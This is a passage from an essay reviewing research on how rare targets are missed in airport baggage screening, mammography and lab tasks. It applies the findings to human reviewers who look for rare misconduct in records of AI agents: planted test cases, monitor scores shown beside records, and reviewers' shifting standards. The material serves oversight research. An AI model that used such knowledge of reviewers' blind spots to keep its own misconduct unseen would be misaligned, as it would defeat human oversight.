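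One reason the players did so much worse may be unfamiliarity. Everyone in the laboratory knew what a hammer looked like, but players had little practice at recognising items they had hardly ever come across in the game. Some rare items were also harder to see than others. Biggs, Adamo and Mitroff (2014) examined this in *Rare, but obviously there*, using data from the same game. Players still found some rare items quite often, and among items in fewer than 0.15% of bags, they tended to miss the ones that stood out less. Frequency explained more of the differences in detection than visibility did, but neither explained all of them.

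Part of the drop could be sensible. Someone with a d′ of 3 who only wants to be right as often as possible should miss about 79% of targets at a prevalence of 0.1%, and a player who can lose only points has little reason to aim for anything else. We also don't know who the players were, how closely they were paying attention, or whether they cared about finding every target. Mitroff told the Association for Psychological Science that his group had replicated the effect several times and had collected roughly 1.5 billion searches. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but more data from the same game can't show how a professional would do at a checkpoint. The game is good evidence that detection keeps getting worse as prevalence falls well below 1%, but weaker evidence of how much worse it would get at an airport.

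The game's frequencies are for particular items, and players kept finding other prohibited items in the meantime. Mitroff and Biggs point to a parallel in mammography, where about 0.5% of cases involve cancer but one warning sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Particular kinds of AI misconduct could likewise be much rarer than misconduct overall. If 1% of records contained serious misconduct, divided equally among twenty kinds, each kind would appear in one record in 2,000, so a reviewer could report misconduct every day and still have almost no experience of any given kind.

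If a type of misconduct occurs in one record in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 5,000 records has about a 61% chance of never encountering a case. If reviewers did as badly as the players, they would recognise about 27 of every 100 cases they saw. A company that estimated the frequency of the misconduct from their reports would then think it about a quarter as common as it is, and might decide that it wasn't worth looking for. Nobody has shown that reviewers do this badly. But a test in which 5% of records contain misconduct would not show whether they do, because performance at 5% may be a poor guide to performance at 0.01%.

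### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Many airports make threats artificially common with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied the software at a European airport, where it added a fictitious threat to 2.9% of cabin bags. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, mostly of improvised bombs. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictitious. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it; otherwise, staff examine the bag. The software also tells screeners when they have missed a fictitious threat.

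According to the rule for the best cut-off, fictitious threats could greatly reduce misses. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a real bomb, and that a screener with a d′ of 3 wants only to be right as often as possible. Without fictitious threats, the screener should demand so much evidence that they would miss 99.9% of bombs. If fictitious threats make 2.9% of bags appear to contain a threat, a screener with the same goal should miss only about 37% of bombs, while rejecting about 38 of every 10,000 harmless bags. Fictitious threats have the same effect on the cut-off as a higher penalty for misses, so the screener doesn't need to be told that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

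A prevalence of 2.9% is still low. In the laboratory, volunteers missed about 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1% or 2%. At best, then, threat image projection makes targets rare instead of extremely rare. It still seems to help. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made their work more engaging. US rules treat the system's performance data as sensitive security information, so outsiders have little chance to check how well it works there.

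Airports also use the software to measure screeners' performance. In the European Union, a screener whose hit rate on fictitious threats falls below a threshold has to do extra training, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score. Buser and colleagues examined how trustworthy the score is by analysing about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years.

They first checked whether the score was reliable, meaning that a screener would get a similar score if measured again. Reliability runs from 0, when differences between screeners are pure chance, to 1, when none of them are. About 100 fictitious threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy. That is adequate for a first impression, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. They found that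 a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, describes how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long:

**new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)**

By this formula, going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many fictitious threats, or about 390. At 2.9% prevalence, a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags to see that many. Anyone who plants known misconduct among AI records to grade individual reviewers would have a similar problem, because with only a handful of planted cases they couldn't tell a poor reviewer from an unlucky one.

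A screener's score can be reliable without reflecting how well they detect real objects. Screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the fictitious images looked unrealistic, so they may sometimes have been spotting flaws in the images instead of weapons. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores were more likely to pass these tests. This is the best evidence that the score reflects real detection, especially as an earlier study had found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

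But the score is only a hit rate. For cabin bags, the airport's system recorded hits and misses on fictitious threats and had no corresponding set of bags known to be harmless. A screener can therefore improve the score by rejecting more bags, without getting better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. The airport may want screeners to reject bags more readily, but it can't tell from the score whether they are doing that or have become better at detecting threats. Systems that show complete images of test bags, some with a threat and some without, can measure false alarms as well.

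If every bomb a screener has found was fictitious, the screener might also come to assume that the next one is a test. This should do little harm at an airport, because the software immediately shows whether the bomb is real. A company that planted fictitious misconduct among AI records would need an equally quick way to tell its reviewers that a case was real.

### What the probe experiments found

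Adding known targets to a search may help people find the others, as well as measure their performance. In the one remedy that worked in their 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search of 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, with ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. Volunteers got feedback only during the bursts, but they found more of the rare weapons in the rest of the search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they also raised more false alarms. The bursts apparently shifted their criterion for reporting a weapon without improving their sensitivity.

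In four experiments from January 2026, Becker and colleagues instead inserted test displays, which they called probes, into the search. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes. Each student searched one block of 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Another block had 250 displays of the same kind plus 50 probes with feedback. Some students got the probes in a single burst halfway through, with a T in half of them. For the others, all 50 probes contained a T and came at random points.

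Both methods raised the detection rate for the ordinary Ts, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. Students also searched for longer before answering "absent", averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Scattered probes would suit a workplace better than bursts, because they interrupt real work only briefly and provide a running record of performance.

The later experiments used two targets, a T and an O, each appearing in 10% of the ordinary displays. In the third, 32 people searched among 24 shapes while a camera tracked their eyes. Probes raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked at about 16 or 17 shapes before correctly answering "absent", with or without probes. But with probes, the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

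The fourth experiment tested whether people need the feedback. Half of the 81 participants got feedback on the probes, while for the other half the probes were indistinguishable from ordinary displays. Probes helped both groups, raising the overall detection rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. The researchers concluded that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because without it people miss about 30% of probes, and the missed ones can't have this effect.

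The results fit this explanation. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Counting ordinary displays and probes together, the more common letter rose from 10% of displays to 27.5%, while the other rose from 10% to only 12.5%. Detection of the more common letter improved by 8.4 percentage points, from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other improved by 3.0 points, which could have been chance.

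False alarms did not measurably increase in any of the four experiments and stayed at around 2% or less. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes improve sensitivity, although false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or the criterion. But the fourth experiment could easily have missed a small increase. If the probes had only made people more willing to report a target, by just enough to explain the extra hits, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.5%, assuming equal-width curves. Each person saw 120 ordinary displays without a target per block, so that is less than one extra false alarm per person. At a checkpoint, the same increase would mean about 55 more needless searches for every 10,000 bags. The eye-tracking results do suggest that people searched better, but they don't show that probes would avoid extra false alarms in a task where harmless items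 look more like targets. Even when you look straight at it, a bomb in a suitcase full of electronics is easier to confuse with harmless items than a T is with an L.

The experiments also used far more probes than an airport could. To make one kind of weapon appear in 27.5% of bags, the software would have to interrupt more than a quarter of all inspections. Inserted targets also don't always work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did no better than a second searcher in a simulation of breast screening.

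### Threats that nobody thought to plant

A bigger problem is that the real threat may not resemble anything in the library. In the second probe experiment, with 160 people, some participants saw probes of only one letter. Their detection of that letter improved more than in any other condition, but their detection of the other letter did not improve. One reason may be that all 50 probes contained the favoured letter, which reduced the other letter's share of displays from 10% to 7.5%. Probes for one threat can therefore make every other threat a smaller share of what the searcher sees.

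Training has similar limits. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. People became better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but not at scanning the bag. Much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the knives. Kramer told Innovations Report, in *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*, that there "wasn't a lot of transfer".

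Real threats may have more in common than an O and a T do, though. In the 2007 experiments, people looking for any kind of tool found more of the rare tools when another tool was common. Becker and colleagues suggest that a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might likewise prepare screeners for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. Varied images are therefore probably more useful than repeated ones. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Covert tests can't show whether this is enough, because the people who run them also have to choose a threat they already know about.

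Another approach is to teach people what is harmless. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, researchers trained novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, then had them search simulated bags for threats. Across four experiments, the novices could search effectively by ruling out items they knew were safe. This could help screeners find a weapon that no library contains, as long as it doesn't resemble a permitted object.

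The equivalent for reviewers of AI behaviour would be to study many ordinary records until unusual conduct of any kind stands out. This is harder than with luggage because a hairdryer looks much the same from one year to the next, while a new model may work differently from the last one. Reviewers would then have to relearn what is ordinary. Trivial incidents are also common in these records, and a reviewer who has learned to dismiss them could dismiss a serious case that begins in the same way.

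## Breast cancer screening in a working clinic

The airport officers in the 2013 study knew they were taking a test, and the smartphone players had nothing at stake. Observing professionals miss rare targets in their ordinary work is harder, because researchers have to know where the targets are without the professionals noticing anything unusual. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) managed this in the breast screening service of an American hospital, in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*.

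The researchers assembled 100 mammograms (breast X-rays). Fifty showed a cancer, including some that one radiologist had missed but a colleague could see when looking at the image again. The other 50 came from women who had remained cancer-free for at least two years. Over nine months, the researchers added these cases under fictitious names to the queue of 14 specialist radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%.

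Each case went to one radiologist, who decided as usual whether to call the woman back for more tests. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, and anyone who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned then that it was planted. None said they had recognised a planted case as out of place.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The researchers left out any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. The table shows the error rates, with the d′ and c they imply if the two bell curves have the same width.

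| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The difference in misses was larger than chance would be likely to produce, but the difference in false alarms was not. The pattern was the same when the researchers limited the clinic readings to those of the six people who also came to the laboratory.

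In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 could be seen. The count doesn't show much more than that. If each reader had an independent 88% chance of finding any given cancer, all six would find the same seven in 15, or about 46%, even if the clinic had missed cancers at random.

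The criterion differed between the settings by 0.44, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3. The difference in d′ was about as large but much less certain, with a margin of roughly 0.6, because only one reader saw each planted case in the clinic. If the radiologists had only become more willing to call women back, finding 88% of the cancers would have meant wrongly recalling about 42% of the healthy women, rather than the actual 27%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that rarity lowers d′ for mammograms, which may be right, but 50 cancers are too few to establish it.

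### What else differed between clinic and laboratory

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, radiologists believed that recalling a healthy woman would frighten her and send her for more tests, and clinics try to limit needless recalls. In the laboratory, a false alarm harmed nobody, and the radiologists knew that researchers were scoring them. According to the rule for the best cut-off, less harmful false alarms should make a searcher more liberal, just as more common targets should. Radiologists who responded only to the change in consequences could therefore have produced the same pattern of errors.

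Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed they were reading real patients' images. This is a good answer to the claim that they made less effort there, but it doesn't address the possibility that they had better reasons to avoid false alarms in the clinic.

A cleaner comparison would be very hard to arrange. Radiologists would notice at once if half, or even a tenth, of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at realistic prevalence would take too long. But experiments on cytologists, who examine cells from cervical smears for signs of cancer, provide some of the missing evidence. Wolfe notes that he and Evans found a similar pattern in these experiments in 2011.

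The cytologists judged photographs of cells, of which either 50% or 2% to 5% were abnormal. In Boston, the miss rate rose from 17% when abnormal cells were common to 30% when they were rare. In South Wales, where the cytologists also had to mark where the abnormality was, it rose from 27% to 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so we can't compare their miss rates. No patient's treatment depended on the answers at either prevalence, so a change in consequences can't explain the extra misses.

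Wolfe suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of all misses in breast screening. If prevalence explained the whole gap between clinic and laboratory, the radiologists' results would put the share at 60%. The cytologists' results, which have fewer competing explanations, imply 43% in Boston and 36% in South Wales. Half is therefore possible but may be too high. The estimate means only that this share of misses would disappear if cancer were as common in the clinic as in the laboratory, and clinics cannot make it that common.

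Whatever caused the gap, it shows that a test can overstate how well professionals do in their daily work. A hospital that relied on the laboratory session would have concluded that its radiologists missed about one in eight of these cancers, when they missed nearly one in three in daily work. A company could likewise overrate its reviewers if it tests them on AI records with plenty of planted misconduct.

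### Steady accuracy, moving cut-off

Earlier laboratory work with medical readers seemed to show that prevalence hardly mattered. In 2003, David Gur's group had 14 readers look for lung nodules, interstitial disease (which affects the tissue around the air sacs) and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) at five levels of prevalence. The group detected no effect of prevalence on accuracy, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

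To draw this curve, researchers ask readers to rate how confident they are that each image shows disease. They then pick a cut-off on the rating scale, count every image above it as a "present" answer, and work out the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Repeating this for every cut-off, from the strictest to the most lenient, gives a series of points that form the curve. The area under it is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never confuses the two kinds of image. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with disease gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen image without. If the two bell curves have the same width, then

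**area = Φ(d′/√2)**

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The searcher with d′ = 2 in the earlier example missed far more targets with the strict cut-off than with the neutral one, but both cut-offs are points on the same curve, so the area is 0.92 either way. The area takes in every cut-off that a reader might use and therefore can't reveal which one the reader does use.

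In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reexamined the ratings in the data and found that they changed with prevalence by about the same amount for images with and without disease. Adding the same amount to every rating leaves the images in the same order, so the area under the curve does not change.

But the ratings moved in the opposite direction from what the clinic results would suggest. Readers were more confident that an image showed disease when disease was rarer. If they had recalled every patient above a fixed rating, they would have missed fewer cases at low prevalence. Evans and colleagues correctly cite this work as consistent with a criterion shift, but it doesn't support the particular shift they found. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, low prevalence can make people either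 more conservative or more liberal, and whether they get feedback on each answer can determine which.

Another experiment changed only what radiologists believed about prevalence. Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 experienced radiologists chest X-rays to search for lung nodules. Half of the 30 images were abnormal, but the researchers told them at different times to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. The time radiologists spent on each image changed significantly, but the area under the curve did not. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which draws on this study and a similar one, puts the average time on a normal image at 8 to 10 seconds when radiologists expected the least disease and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most.

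So a statement about prevalence alone can halve the time an expert spends looking, as a quitting threshold would predict. Looking longer didn't measurably improve accuracy here, but the lowest prevalence the radiologists were told was 30%, about a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening.

### Were the radiologists too strict?

The clinic's cut-off would have been best at 1% prevalence if a missed cancer were about 80 times as bad as a needless recall. At the usual 0.3%, a miss would have had to be about 270 times as bad. In the laboratory, the same radiologists behaved as if a miss were only 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

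Someone who followed the rule and gave misses and false alarms the same relative weight in both places would have moved the criterion by about 3. The radiologists moved it by 0.44, far less than the rule recommends. If they gave false alarms extra weight in the clinic, that would explain part of the 0.44, and their reaction to rarity would be smaller still. Their 30% miss rate therefore doesn't show that rarity made them irrationally reluctant to report cancer.

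The clinic's radiologists may still have missed too many cancers. Suppose that a clinic screens 10,000 women, 30 of whom have cancer, and that its radiologists could perform as they did in the laboratory. They would find about 5 more cancers and wrongly recall about 700 more women, or roughly 130 for each extra cancer. If they became more willing to recall women but no better at telling which images show cancer, they would wrongly recall more than 400 women for each extra cancer. Evans and colleagues consider caution about reporting rare events sensible in most of life but doubt that it suits cancer screening.

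These figures depend on the planted cases being typical, and the healthy ones may not have been. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For every 1,000 women screened, clinics recalled 41.9 and found cancer in 6.2, so the false-alarm rate was less than 4%, compared with 20% for the planted cases. Programmes differ in how readily they recall women, but a gap this wide suggests that some of the planted healthy cases looked unusually suspicious.

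### A second reader or planted targets

Many screening programmes guard against misses by having two radiologists read every mammogram. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compares double and single reading for the same 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The 11 extra cancers came with 44 more recalls and 119 more women asked back early. That is a modest number of extra alarms. Most of the burden is labour, since radiologists had to read about 2,600 mammograms a second time for each extra cancer.

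If two readers each missed 30% of cancers independently, together they would miss only 9%. In practice they tend to miss the same ones. In the 2007 baggage experiments, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts, a second searcher often overlooked the same threat as the first. In a later experiment with mammograms, *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found that two readers did miss fewer cancers than one. Reading side by side made pairs better at telling images with cancer from images without, while reading separately mainly offset the reluctance to report cancer that comes from seeing it rarely.

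*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether a clinic could make better use of the second reader's time. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The researchers imitated this with seven pairs of volunteers, mostly students, who searched images, 4% of which contained a target. In the alternative protocol, each image had only one initial reader. This halved the number of ordinary images each volunteer searched, leaving time for planted images that all contained a target and raised prevalence to 44%. The volunteers knew about the planted images and got feedback on them, much as airport screeners do on fictitious bombs.

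In the first experiment, people searched for a faint T in visual noise. Planted targets probably raised the hit rate and perhaps the false-alarm rate too, but the evidence that d′ improved was weak. People took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent" with planted targets, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, although the scheme was supposed to leave the workload unchanged.

The second experiment used discs with blurred edges to represent malignant tumours and discs with sharp edges to represent benign ones. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ showed no sign of improving. The researchers advised against trying the scheme in a clinic. Their volunteers had no medical training, and seven pairs is a small sample. Still, the result supports the doubt about Becker's probe experiments, that planting more targets can produce many more false alarms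 when harmless items closely resemble targets.

A company could face the same choice with the people who review its AI agents. Adding a second reviewer takes a predictable amount of time. Planting examples of misconduct seems to take less, but if minor incidents resemble serious ones, it could lead reviewers to send many minor incidents to the next stage of review.

### Cues from a computer

Software can also act as a second reader by marking suspicious areas on the mammogram. In Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, untrained volunteers found more cancers with the software than without it when the marks were right, but fewer when a mark was in the wrong place or the software had marked nothing. They seem to have relied on the marks instead of searching for themselves.

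Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether the timing of the marks could prevent this. In each of two experiments, 20 student volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked the cancer in 60 of those 100, the wrong place in 20 and nothing in the other 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy mammograms, so only about one mark in five pointed to a cancer.

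In the first experiment, volunteers either saw the marks immediately or could ask for them after giving an initial answer. When the marks were optional, volunteers asked for them on only 34% of trials. They missed more cancers with optional marks than with automatic ones (32% versus 26%), but had a lower false-alarm rate (17% versus 30%).

In the second, everyone in the delayed condition had to look at the marks after answering and then answer again. This worked better, with a miss rate of 21%, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not measurably increase. Most of the improvement came from mammograms on which the software had marked the wrong place. When the software was right, the delay led people to miss more cancers (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer.

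Kunar recommends the delayed version for clinics, and US regulators already require radiologists to look at the image alone first. But her volunteers gave their first answers in little more than a second, so we shouldn't expect the same eight-point improvement from radiologists. Telling people more about the software may not help, since people in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* made worse decisions when they learned how accurate it was.

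In a Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists worked in a double-reading arrangement, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a modern AI system. Nobody told them how common cancer was. The table compares their decisions with the original ones from ordinary screening, again with d′ and c calculated from the rates.

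| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 39% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 19% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 25% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Without AI, the criterion was about 1.1 lower than in the original screening, more than twice the difference in the American study. The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and adjusted without meaning to. As in the American study, though, no patient's care depended on the new readings. Two of the three readers co-wrote the paper and presumably knew its purpose.

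This time d′ was lower in the study than in ordinary screening. The study readers had no earlier images or patient histories to consult. The original readers' decisions also helped determine which cases the study counted as cancers, because a recall leads to the tests that reveal a cancer. Swets and colleagues warned against scoring readers against a truth that their own decisions helped determine.

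The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and its advice moved the study readers toward that rate. With the AI, they missed 23 more cancers and wrongly recalled 71 fewer healthy women. They also spent 13 seconds per mammogram on the two readings instead of 21. The AI could not have prevented nearly as many wrong recalls in ordinary screening, because the original readers had wrongly recalled only 6 of the 379 healthy women.

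After seeing the AI's output, the readers withdrew a suspicion 168 times and raised a new one 6 times. About a third of the withdrawn suspicions had been correct. On its own, the AI missed 31% of the cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 4%. This implies a d′ of about 2.2, so the AI alone distinguished cases with cancer from those without better than the radiologists did with its help.

People who review AI agents are in a similar position if a monitor's score appears beside each record. A low score gives them a reason to drop a suspicion they would otherwise have pursued, and the monitor's threshold may have been set for a different mix of records. Recording the reviewer's own judgement before revealing the score would at least show how often reviewers drop a suspicion this way, and whether the reviewer's first judgement or the score was right.

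## Coloured dots, feedback and the opposite effect

In most of the experiments so far, people grew more reluctant to answer "present" as targets became rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported a shift in the other direction. When clear examples of something became rare, people began to count borderline examples as well. If prevalence-induced concept change happens in AI review, reviewers who see less and less serious misconduct will start to treat minor incidents as serious, rather than become more likely to report nothing.

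### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. The dots came in 100 shades from very purple to very blue, and the students got no feedback on their answers. For some students, 50% of the dots came from the bluer half of the range throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st and stayed there.

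Students whose mix of dots never changed judged the last 200 the same way as the first 200. Students who saw blue dots become rare ended up calling some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue.

The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. In an experiment with 39 students, they warned those in the changing group that blue dots would become less common. In another, with 91 students, they asked some to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. In a third, with 37 students, they cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% in a single step for some. The shift appeared every time, mainly in the middle of the colour range. The bonus reduced it by about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure, but students who got the instruction without the bonus shifted more than students who got neither. In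 an experiment with 22 students where blue dots became more common instead, the students called fewer of the middle shades blue.

The effect also appeared with faces and research proposals. In one experiment, 48 students judged a series of 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see a threat in faces they had previously judged harmless. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using ratings from a separate group of 356 people. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

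This last task is the closest to reviewing records of AI behaviour, because the students read descriptions of conduct and decided whether it was acceptable. But each description was a few dozen words long and the decisions had no consequences for anyone, so the experiment can't show how large the shift would be in a real job.

Changing one's standard isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should settle for speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. Their tasks had no objectively correct answers, so they didn't calculate d′ or c. A student who rejects the itching-plant proposal hasn't made the kind of error that someone makes by overlooking a hammer. The problem is that the same student might have approved it earlier in the session.

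### Adding feedback to the dots

Levari's and Wolfe's findings seemed to contradict each other, so the two of them and three other researchers repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback on each answer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 51 online volunteers, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each condition, 50% of the first 200 dots came from the bluer half of the colour range, compared with 10% of the other 400.

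When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more if they didn't, as Levari's students had. Their d′ hardly changed in either case, so the difference was in their criterion. The conservative shift seems to be the stronger one, since it was about twice as large as the liberal shift in a pilot experiment.

Another 48 volunteers judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Feedback again made them conservative when rounded shapes became rare. Without feedback, only people who had not yet done the feedback condition became more liberal. Those who had done it first kept the strict standard they learned there.

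The two shifts also affected different dots. With feedback, volunteers at low prevalence sometimes failed to call even the bluest dots blue. Quick, careless responses may explain part of this, since people also answered slightly faster when targets were rare. Without feedback, volunteers became more liberal, mostly by calling more borderline dots blue. A reviewer who becomes stricter may therefore miss blatant cases, while a more lenient one mainly flags extra doubtful cases.

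### Watching one's answers or one's errors

Lyu and colleagues explain both shifts by what people can keep track of. People know roughly how often they answer "present", but they can count their errors only if someone points them out. Suppose a searcher with d′ = 2 keeps a neutral cut-off while prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. The numbers per 100 items would change as follows.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
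|---|---|---|
| "Present" answers | 50 | 23 |
| Misses | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 8 | 14 |

Without feedback, the searcher notices only that they are answering "present" half as often. That could mean targets are rarer, or that the searcher has become too strict. A searcher who suspects the second will start to accept weaker evidence and count borderline items as targets.

With feedback, the searcher can see that about nine in ten errors are now false alarms. The searcher naturally corrects for this by answering "present" less often, which leads to more misses. This is similar to the error-balancing that Schwark and colleagues proposed, and Lyu and colleagues think people probably do it unconsciously.

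One of Levari's results weakens the explanation for the liberal shift. Students shifted even after a warning that blue dots would become less common, which gave them less reason to blame their own strictness for finding fewer blue dots. Lyu and colleagues reply that people may not allow enough for a change in prevalence even when they know about it. That is possible, especially as the warning gave no numbers.

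Levari and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which people judge each item against those they have seen recently. A bluish-purple dot would then look bluer after a long run of purple ones, whatever the observer knew about prevalence. Feedback could prevent this by fixing the boundary between blue and purple. But a fixed boundary wouldn't by itself make people stricter than before, so the error-based account is still needed to explain the low-prevalence effect. The experiments don't show which explanation of the liberal shift is right, and both could be.

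### Hazards on the road

Because there is no clear boundary between blue and other colours, people learned from feedback on the dots what counted as blue as well as how common it was. Tasks with clearer answers are a better test of how removing feedback affects how often people miss targets.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard video clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. Each driver watched 440 clips, half of which contained a hazard, and another 500, 4% of which did. Three groups of 16 drivers got different feedback.

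| Feedback after each answer | Misses at 50% | Misses at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

With full feedback, the miss rate more than doubled when hazards became rare. Without feedback, the researchers found no reliable change in misses or the criterion. The small difference they did find was towards more misses, so they saw no sign of the opposite effect.

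Full feedback did make drivers right more often at 4% prevalence. They were correct on about 97% of clips, while the rates for drivers without feedback imply about 93%. In 500 clips, the group with feedback missed about 8 of the 20 hazards and raised 7 false alarms, compared with about 5 misses and 28 false alarms in the group without it. According to the rule for the best cut-off, the drivers with feedback behaved as if a missed hazard were about twice as bad as a false alarm, and the drivers without it as if it were nearly nine times as bad. The second figure is surely closer to the truth on a real road. Telling people whether each answer is right teaches them to be right often, and when targets are rare, they can do that by raising fewer false alarms even if they miss more targets.

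The criterion of drivers who were told only about their misses still rose by 0.40, which should not have happened if people became conservative solely because they noticed their false alarms. One possible reason is that a driver who answered "no hazard" and heard nothing could infer that the answer was right, and after a few hundred such trials would know that hazards were rare. Feedback may therefore work partly by teaching people the prevalence, not only by drawing attention to one kind of error.

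The drivers given "no feedback" still saw their overall percentage correct every 60 clips, and the instructions had told them when hazards would be rare. With only 16 people and 20 rare hazards per person, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest shift.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found such a shift when they reanalysed the same data. Forty-eight other drivers had rated each clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). Song and Wolfe used these ratings to estimate how hazardous a clip had to be for participants to call it a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold was 0.30 higher with full feedback and 0.13 higher, less than half as much, without feedback.

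With full feedback, rarity raised the miss rate even for the most hazardous quarter of the hazards, by 12 percentage points, compared with 32 points for the least hazardous quarter. In a further experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues explained the low-prevalence effect to 16 drivers and told them to look out for rare hazards, while another 16 got no such briefing. The briefing made no detectable difference. Across both groups, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%.

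### Blood cells, moles and letters

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested whether professionals respond to feedback in the same way. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The participants were 25 novices, who first had a short training session, and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists. Each participant judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, blast cells appeared in half of the first 120 images and in 20% of the rest.

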